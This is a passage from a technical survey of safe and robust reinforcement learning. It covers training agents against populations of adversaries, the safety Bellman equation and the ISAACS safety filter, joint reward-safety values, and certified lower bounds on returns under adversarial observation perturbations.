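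A penalty on distance was therefore enough to speed up learning but did not reliably provide safety, while a fixed limit on distance did both. The repulsion terms in SAAC and AdvEx-RL are also soft, although AdvEx-RL adds a hard switch. The experiments behind this comparison used simple simulated systems with five runs each, and Daoudi and colleagues consider the known confidence function a strong assumption for more complex systems.

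Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, use closeness and distance together. In their setting, an industrial plant records data under one set of policies, retrains offline and deploys the new policies. They train ten policies at a time. For safety, each policy must stay near the actions in the recorded data or keep certain sensor readings within fixed bounds. For exploration, the training objective rewards a larger gap between the paths of the two most similar policies. One of the ten is exempt from this reward, and only that one counts in the evaluation.

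With fixed bounds, the cost on a simulated plant fell from 216.5 in the original data to 182.7 after four rounds, compared with 188.9 without the reward for diversity. With the softer rule of staying near the data, the gain from diversity was within the variation between runs. Najib and colleagues point out that this rule also weakens as a safety criterion from round to round, because more varied data make more actions look familiar. If a plant's policies drifted gradually, the drift would count as normal under this rule.

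### What each design must know in advance

The designs differ most in what somebody has to supply before training starts.

| Design | Reference policy | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| AGAC | The agent's own past | Nothing about danger, and it gives no protection |
| SAAC | A danger-seeking policy learned from the agent's steps | A signal for risk or broken constraints, and a target distance |
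| AdvEx-RL | A danger-seeking policy that acts for itself | A signal for violations, a place where accidents are harmless, and a threshold |
| Local guides | A safe policy for the dangerous region | That policy, a map of where it works, and a limit on corrections |
| Iterative batches | Recorded behaviour or fixed bounds | Acceptable past data, or safe ranges and the effect of actions on them |

A designer who can define an accident but does not know how to avoid one can use a danger-seeking adversary. If a working emergency procedure exists, the designer can instead keep the agent's policy close to it, without risking accidents in training. This second option gives firmer protection in the region the procedure covers, but none outside it.

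### Training against several adversaries

Distance between adversaries can also matter, because an agent that trains against one opponent may learn to beat only that one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that walks east while an adversary produces wind from the north or south. If the adversary always chooses north, the robot learns to lean north and falls over when the wind stops or changes direction.

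A simple example shows the effect of adding a second adversary. Suppose the wind is either 1 or −1, and the robot chooses a lean u without sensing the wind. Its loss is (u + wind)². Against a constant wind of 1, the best lean is −1, which gives no loss, but if the wind is then −1, the loss is 4. Against two adversaries, one for each direction, the best lean is 0, and the loss is 1 in either case. Adding ordinary random noise to a single adversary does not have the same effect, because gusts that change direction at every step cancel out, unlike a steady wind.

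The method, RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations), draws one adversary at random at the start of each episode. The agent learns from every episode, and each adversary learns only from the episodes it is drawn for. The adversary adds a disturbance to the agent's action, up to a quarter of the agent's range. Nothing in the objective makes the adversaries differ, so Vinitsky and colleagues rely on different starting weights, noise in training, and the fact that an agent that specialises against one adversary becomes vulnerable to another.

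The researchers first tested for overfitting by exchanging adversaries between training runs. Agents trained against a single adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs, although all the adversaries had the same strength limit. Agents trained against three adversaries did about equally well against their own and the others. The adversaries in the groups of three might have been weaker, so the researchers also changed the robots' physical properties. The table gives the average return over eight friction settings not used in training or tuning, with ten runs per method.

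| Robot | No adversary | Random mass and friction | One adversary | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one raised the return by 75% on Hopper. Five adversaries raised it by 13% on HalfCheetah, and extra adversaries made almost no difference on Ant. Training with random masses and frictions did as well as training against a population of adversaries on Hopper and better on Ant, but it failed on HalfCheetah, where the random range included very slippery floors and the agent specialised in them. With a better range, random training did best on HalfCheetah too. With a population, the designer therefore doesn't have to choose a range, but the results are not generally better than those of random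 training with a well-chosen range.

More adversaries did not always help. In tests on Hopper with up to eleven adversaries, the return rose up to three and then tended to fall. Total experience was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population had less training, and the agent may have learned to exploit weak opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues leave open why populations help. A single adversary that drew a random number at the start of each episode, and could use it to choose north or south, might do as well as a population.

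### Newer work on opponents and diversity

Results from 2025 and 2026 do not show that a larger or more varied set of opponents is always better. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for two turbines while an adversary falsified its readings of wind, power and turbine angle. They compared training each new controller against only the latest adversary, against all earlier adversaries, or alongside a single adversary that kept learning.

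Training against only the latest adversary produced the controller with the best worst case, in which it generated 7.9% more power than turbines that simply face the wind. A controller trained with random sensor errors lost 39% in its worst case. But training against only the latest adversary also produced controllers that no longer worked well with correct sensors, and the successful controller was the best of several generations. Training against the whole collection of adversaries gave better results under normal conditions in nearly every generation. Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly change the results.

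*StarCraft+* (2025), which compares algorithms for teams of agents in a strategy game, gives similar evidence. Teams that trained against one opponent that learned alongside them did slightly better than teams that trained against a mixture of opponents, perhaps because an opponent that adapts supplies enough variety by itself.

How a method picks opponents from a population also matters. In a pursuit game in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026), pursuers won about 47% of games when opponents were selected by a ranking, 41% when selected at random and 37% when selected by their behaviour. A separate measure of robustness was nearly the same for every selection rule. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that population methods need more computation, remain sensitive to how the adversaries are tuned and gain less and less as the population grows.

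*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trains a group of agents with an explicit reward for behaving differently from each other, which RAP lacks. It measures the distance between agents using designer-chosen features of their behavior over a whole episode, rather than the KL divergence between their action probabilities. This avoids one weakness of KL divergence, which counts two policies as different even if their different actions lead into the same pit.

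Their objective adds up the quality f of all policies and subtracts, for each pair,

√(f₁f₂) × exp(−d²/ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the two behaviours and ℓ sets how far the repulsion reaches. Exact gradients of this objective can reward a policy for getting worse. If two policies behave identically and have qualities of 9 and 1, the total is 10 − 3 = 7. If the weaker one drops to 0.5, the total rises to 7.4. Hedayatian and colleagues found that this reversal made training extremely unstable and pushed policies into useless behaviour from which they seldom recovered. Their algorithm therefore always gives the task its full weight and caps the repulsion. The aim is variety among good agents, and they did not test it on adversaries or for safety.

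*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) guards against a similar failure in cooperative games. Each policy's reward is the score it achieves with a copy of itself, minus a quarter of its average score with the other policies. This reward alone would encourage policies to sabotage one another, so the method also requires each policy to be a best response to some possible partner. This requirement rules out behaviour that no sensible player would choose.

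Variety matters in testing as much as in training. Andam and colleagues trained attackers with 432 different settings against each of six defences and compared the strongest 5% for each. These sets overlapped little, so an attacker tuned to break one agent is a poor test of another's safety. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 216 attackers. Random samples of up to 56 settings never included an attack as strong as the best from the full set. Averages were also misleading. In one comparison of five agents, some attackers could completely defeat the agent that ranked first by both mean and median.

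## Adversaries for hard safety limits, and certificates

A Lagrangian penalty limits the average cost of an episode, and training against varied opponents makes failures rarer. Neither is enough when a designer must rule out a failure, such as a robot arm striking a person.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* why a limit on average cost is fragile. When breaking the limit would bring more reward, the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit, so a small error in its observations can push it over. An attacker can do this by falsifying observations in a way that raises the agent's reward. The original policy already earned the most reward possible within the limit, so any extra must come from breaking it. An operator who watches only for a drop in reward would miss such an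 attack.

### The safety Bellman equation

If a system must never cross a limit, an episode should be judged by its worst moment. Let g(s) be the safety margin of state s, which is negative exactly when the system has failed. An episode with margins 5, 4, −1, 6 and 7 has a higher total than one with a margin of 1 throughout, but only the second is safe. Scoring each episode by its lowest margin gives −1 and 1, so the safe episode ranks higher.

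The agent tries to make the lowest margin as high as possible, and the adversary tries to make it as low as possible. With a for the agent's action, b for the adversary's and s′ for the resulting state, the value of this game is

V(s) = max over a of min over b of min{ g(s), V(s′) }.

The last minimum takes the smaller of the present margin and the lowest margin still to come. The adversary chooses after seeing the agent's action. If V(s) is at least zero, some policy starting from state s keeps the system out of failure forever, whatever the adversary does.

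Suppose an agent stands at a whole-number position x on a line with a wall at 0. Touching the wall is a failure and ends the episode, so the margin is x − 1. Each turn, the agent can move one step away from the wall. If the adversary can push it back one step, the moves cancel, so V(x) = x − 1 and the agent can stay safe from any starting position of 1 or more. If the adversary can push it back two steps, the agent loses one step per turn and touches the wall after x turns, so V(x) = −1 everywhere and no starting position is safe.

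A limit on discounted cost can permit a starting point from which a crash is certain. If touching the wall costs 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted cost from position 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, which is within a limit of 0.05.

The safety equation also needs a discount factor for learning, because without one it can have several solutions. Against the one-step push, it reduces to V(x) = min{x − 1, V(x)}, and a wrong answer such as V(x) = −5 satisfies this too. The discounted version has only one solution:

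V(s) = (1−γ) g(s) + γ × max over a of min over b of min{ g(s), V(s′) }.

This brings back some of the original problem. Against the two-step push, the discounted value at γ = 0.99 is positive from position 14 up, even though the agent always loses. At γ = 0.999, it is wrongly positive from position 45 up. The sign of V is therefore reliable only as γ approaches 1.

### ISAACS and the safety filter

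A computer can solve the safety equation on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and about six is the practical maximum. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, approximate the solution by training an agent and an adversary with soft actor-critic. Their joint critic moves towards the target

(1−γ) g(s′) + γ min{ g(s′), Q(s′, a′, b′) }.

The agent learns to raise Q and the adversary to lower it. The adversary gets several updates for each update of the agent, which keeps the adversary close to its best response to the agent. In each episode, the algorithm picks the agent's opponent from a collection of earlier adversaries, choosing the more successful ones more often.

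The resulting safety policy ignores the task. It serves as a fallback for any task controller, through a filter that runs at every time step:

1. Simulate the task controller's proposed action, followed by H steps of the safety policy, without disturbances.
2. Compute a simple controller that steers the system back towards this path if something pushes it off.
3. Compute all the states that the system could reach under any disturbance within a fixed set D.
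4. If none of them is a failure and the commands stay within the motors' limits, execute the proposed action. Otherwise, follow the last fallback plan that passed this check.

This check does not use the learned adversary, because a poor adversary could miss the one disturbance that causes a crash. It can still use the learned safety policy, since a poor one only makes the filter reject more actions than necessary. The adversary helps train that policy. Hsu and colleagues also tested a simpler filter that does simulate the learned adversary, but it has no guarantee.

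Each time the system passes the full check, it provably avoids failure for at least H + 1 steps under every disturbance in D. For an unlimited guarantee, the designer must also know a region where some policy can keep the system safe forever, and the fallback plan must reach that region within the simulated steps.

The guarantee covers modelling errors only if, at every step, they have the same effect as some disturbance in D. In the filter tests, on a small simulated race car, D allowed an error of up to 0.1 in the rate of change of each of five variables: the two position coordinates, speed, heading and steering angle. A real car that skidded by more than this would be outside the guarantee. The filter also approximates the car's motion by linear equations. The proof includes a bound on the resulting error, but the experiments enlarged D by 5% to allow for it. The guarantee therefore holds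 for the tested program only if 5% is enough.

Because the problem had only five variables, Hsu and colleagues could also solve the safety equation on a grid of 91 million cells and use the resulting worst-case adversary for testing. They chose 395 starting states from which the task controller alone would fail.

| How the filter judges an action | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| All disturbances in D, 50 steps ahead | 100% |
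| Simulation against the learned adversary | 99% |
| Sign of the learned critic | 94% |

The full check was also the most cautious of these, since it overrode the task controller more often than the simulation did. With a hand-tuned threshold, the critic also reached 100%, but without a guarantee. The test favoured all three filters, because the learned safety policy could survive from all 395 states. Across the whole grid, that policy failed in 10.4% of the states from which the exact solution stays safe. Simulation against the learned adversary also wrongly predicted safety in 12% of the states where the safety policy fails against the worst-case adversary.

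### One adversary for safety and another for performance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* also trains the task policy, using two adversaries. One adversary may not be enough. In the wall example, suppose the agent earns the most reward close to the wall. An adversary trained to lower this reward pushes the agent away from the wall, so the agent never learns to withstand a push towards it.

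The method therefore trains a safety policy against an adversary that seeks the lowest margin. The resulting safety values identify the robust invariant set, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe under any disturbance. Inside this set, the task policy maximises reward against a performance adversary, but may choose only actions that keep the safety value nonnegative. Outside it, the agent cannot guarantee safety, so the task policy copies the safety policy to keep the violation small.

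Alternating between these updates provably converges to the best safety policy and the best task policy in games with finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics. The neural-network version, DRAC, enforces the restriction on actions through a Lagrangian penalty whose multiplier depends on the state, so the proof no longer applies. In benchmark tests, DRAC outperformed all the baselines by a large margin, whether there was no adversary, a safety adversary or a performance adversary.

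### A single value for reward and safety

With a safety filter, as with AdvEx-RL's switch to a safety policy, the controller can jerk back and forth if the task policy keeps heading for the limit. In October 2026, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a single policy with a single value:

Q(s, a, b) = (1−γ) min{ r, g(s) } + γ min{ r + E[max over a′ of min over b′ of Q(s′, a′, b′)], Q_safe(s, a, b) }.

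Q_safe is the discounted safety value of the current policy. It caps the value, so no reward can make up for a negative safety value. The designer multiplies all margins by a scale K, which determines how often the cap affects safe actions. The table shows this for three actions, with γ close to 1 so that the value is roughly the smaller of the expected reward and K times the safety value.

| Action | Expected reward | Safety value | Joint value, K = 100 | Joint value, K = 1,000 |
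|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the limit | 80 | −0.1 | −10 | −100 |
| Pass close to it | 50 | 0.2 | 20 | 50 |
| Keep far away | 30 | 0.4 | 30 | 30 |

The agent rejects the unsafe action at both scales, but at K = 100 the cap also makes it reject the better of the two safe actions.

Each critic depends on the other, and a small change in Q can switch the policy abruptly. The algorithm therefore updates the safety critic faster than the joint one. Rao and colleagues prove that a tabular version converges to the highest return that any always-safe policy can achieve, if K is large enough and training comes close enough to a safe solution. The required K grows as safe policies come closer to the limit. With rewards of up to 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a smallest safety value of 0.01, the required K is 10,100.

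The proof also assumes that, for every action that could lead out of the safe region, the safety critic is negative under some disturbance. But this critic averages over random next states. If an action leads to a safety value of 10 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 8.9, so the action looks safe. The assumption therefore fails in systems with rare accidents like this. The dual-robustness method avoids the problem by defining safety through the lowest possible outcome.

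An exact calculation shows how much K matters. An object accelerates along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward favours moving towards position 1.2. No method broke the limit, so the comparison covers only each method's average loss of return relative to the best safe policy.

| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Highest-reward action among the safe ones | 0.301 |
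| Filter that steps in only when necessary | 0.452 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.541 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.615 |

Simply excluding unsafe actions did better than the joint value at every scale tested except the largest. The neural-network experiments used scales K of only 200 to 1,200 because a larger K can make training unstable, though their rewards and margins were also different.

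### Comparison with constrained methods

Those experiments tested the neural version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated robot tasks while an adversary pushed the robot's torso. The baselines were a safety filter and three constrained methods: PPO and soft actor-critic with Lagrangian penalties, and PCPO, which updates the policy to increase reward, then moves it back within the limit. Rao and colleagues also trained the constrained methods against an adversary, as in RARL, so the comparison is not just between a robust method and unprepared ones.

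Each cell gives the average return, then the average number of steps per episode that broke a safety limit, over five training runs with 300 test episodes each.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PCPO | PPO, Lagrangian | SAC, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0 | 1,374 / 0 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 / 0 | 973 / 0 | 850 / 0.01 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
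| Ant, speed limit | 941 / 0 | 674 / 0.05 | −1,510 / 0.04 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 |
| Walker2d, speed limit | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 829 / 0.11 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

JointSAC had at most 0.03 violations per episode on every task. JointSAC and the safety filter each had no violations on seven of the 11 tasks, but the filter usually earned far less reward. Where a constrained method earned clearly more reward than JointSAC, it also broke the limit more often.

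These results are little evidence about average limits in general, because the constrained methods had a limit of zero. A cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in practically every episode, so in principle all the methods had to meet the same requirement. The results may differ because JointSAC receives a margin at every step, which shows how close the robot is to the safety limit, while the constrained methods receive a cost of 1 only once the robot has crossed it. With a limit of zero, a Lagrange multiplier can also only rise, which may have held back the returns of two of the baselines. Rao and colleagues also chose K for each robot as the largest value without violations or instability, so safety results influenced the tuning.

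### A driving study with constraints on the agent

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Lagrangian approach but uses a non-zero-sum game, in which the adversary earns reward only for collisions. At each step the adversary picks a target acceleration for the car, then searches for a small error in the car's observations that leads its policy to choose that acceleration. The adversary learns from whole episodes, so it can plan these errors several steps ahead.

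The agent maximises speed and avoids collisions under two constraints. First, when it sees correct observations, its actions must have a low collision risk, as estimated by the adversary's critic. This keeps the car safe when nobody is attacking. Second, its actions under false observations must stay close to those it would take under correct ones.

The test was a left turn across oncoming traffic in a simulator. The table gives the percentage of successful turns for different limits on the observation error. DARRL is an earlier robust method whose adversary considers only one step at a time.

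| Largest error | SAC | SAC, Lagrangian | DARRL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| 0.03 | 35.4 | 16.8 | 57.3 | 74.5 |
| 0.05 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 68.2 | 87.2 |

The Lagrangian penalty alone gave no protection against larger errors, which fits the argument that constrained policies are fragile. The new method was clearly best at the two larger error sizes but slightly behind at the smallest. Fan and colleagues report a relative improvement of at least 27.9%. At the largest error size, the gain over DARRL is 19 percentage points. The constraints reduced collisions, but the car still crashed in 12.8% of turns at that error size.

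The new method's success rate is also higher at an error of 0.05 than at 0.03. The larger range includes every attack in the smaller one, so against the same car a perfect adversary would do at least as much damage at 0.05 as at 0.03. Unless the two rows come from different cars, the adversary at 0.05 failed to find the worst attack.

### What a certificate adds

A trained attacker can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the damage it achieved, and this is true even of the best of the 2,328 attackers in the Advis tests. A certificate is a proved lower bound on performance under every attack of a given size. If an agent's return is 100 normally and 80 under the best known attack, and its certificate is 55, the true worst case lies between 55 and 80. Better attacks may lower the 80, but no attack of the given size can push the return below 55. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) point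 out in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* that certificates end the cycle in which each new defence prompts a new attack.

The calculation applies to a smoothed policy, which adds normally distributed noise to each observation before it acts. If an attacker shifts an observation by a small amount compared with the noise, the policy sees almost the same distribution of inputs as before. For a shift of size ε and noise with standard deviation σ, the total variation distance, which is the largest possible change in the probability of any event, is at most

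2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. At ε = σ/2 this is 0.197. If returns range from 0 to 100 and average 90 without an attack, then shifting the first observation by this much cannot lower the average below about 70.

Li and colleagues extend such bounds from the average return to entropic risk. They find the worst distribution of episodes within a given distance of the normal one by solving an optimisation problem with two unknowns. The inputs come from sampled episodes, so the bound holds with 99% confidence.

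The certificate covers only attacks within a single budget for the whole episode, and the calculation assumes that the attacker uses all of it on the first observation. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that the first error affects everything that follows, and they cite earlier work that reduces more general attackers to this form. Even if the reduction holds, a lasting sensor fault uses up the budget quickly. When the budget limits the Euclidean length of all the errors together, a constant error of 0.1 over 100 steps uses a budget of 1. The certificate also concerns the return, so it cannot show that a robot never touches a wall. Showing that requires a check on the reachable states, like the one in the ISAACS filter.

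### Risk aversion and certified bounds

In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported how risk aversion during training affects these certificates. They trained policies with different degrees of entropic risk aversion and certified each one for both its average return and its entropic risk. The tasks were landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole on a cart and deciding when to replace a machine. Risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, especially for larger attacks. As risk aversion increased, the bounds rose and then fell, because the policies became too conservative. This happened even when the certificate was for the average return.

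The two gaits from the first section, along with a third that barely moves and always returns 3, show how this can happen. Suppose an attack can move a fifth of the probability from a gait's best outcome to its worst.

| Gait | Average without attack | Average under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Steady | 8 | 8 |
| Barely moving | 3 | 3 |

Training a policy with some risk aversion removes the bad outcomes that an attacker could make more likely. Once they are gone, more risk aversion only lowers reward. Li and colleagues therefore tune the risk aversion used in training to get the highest certified bound, even if it differs from the risk aversion that the designer uses to judge the finished policy.
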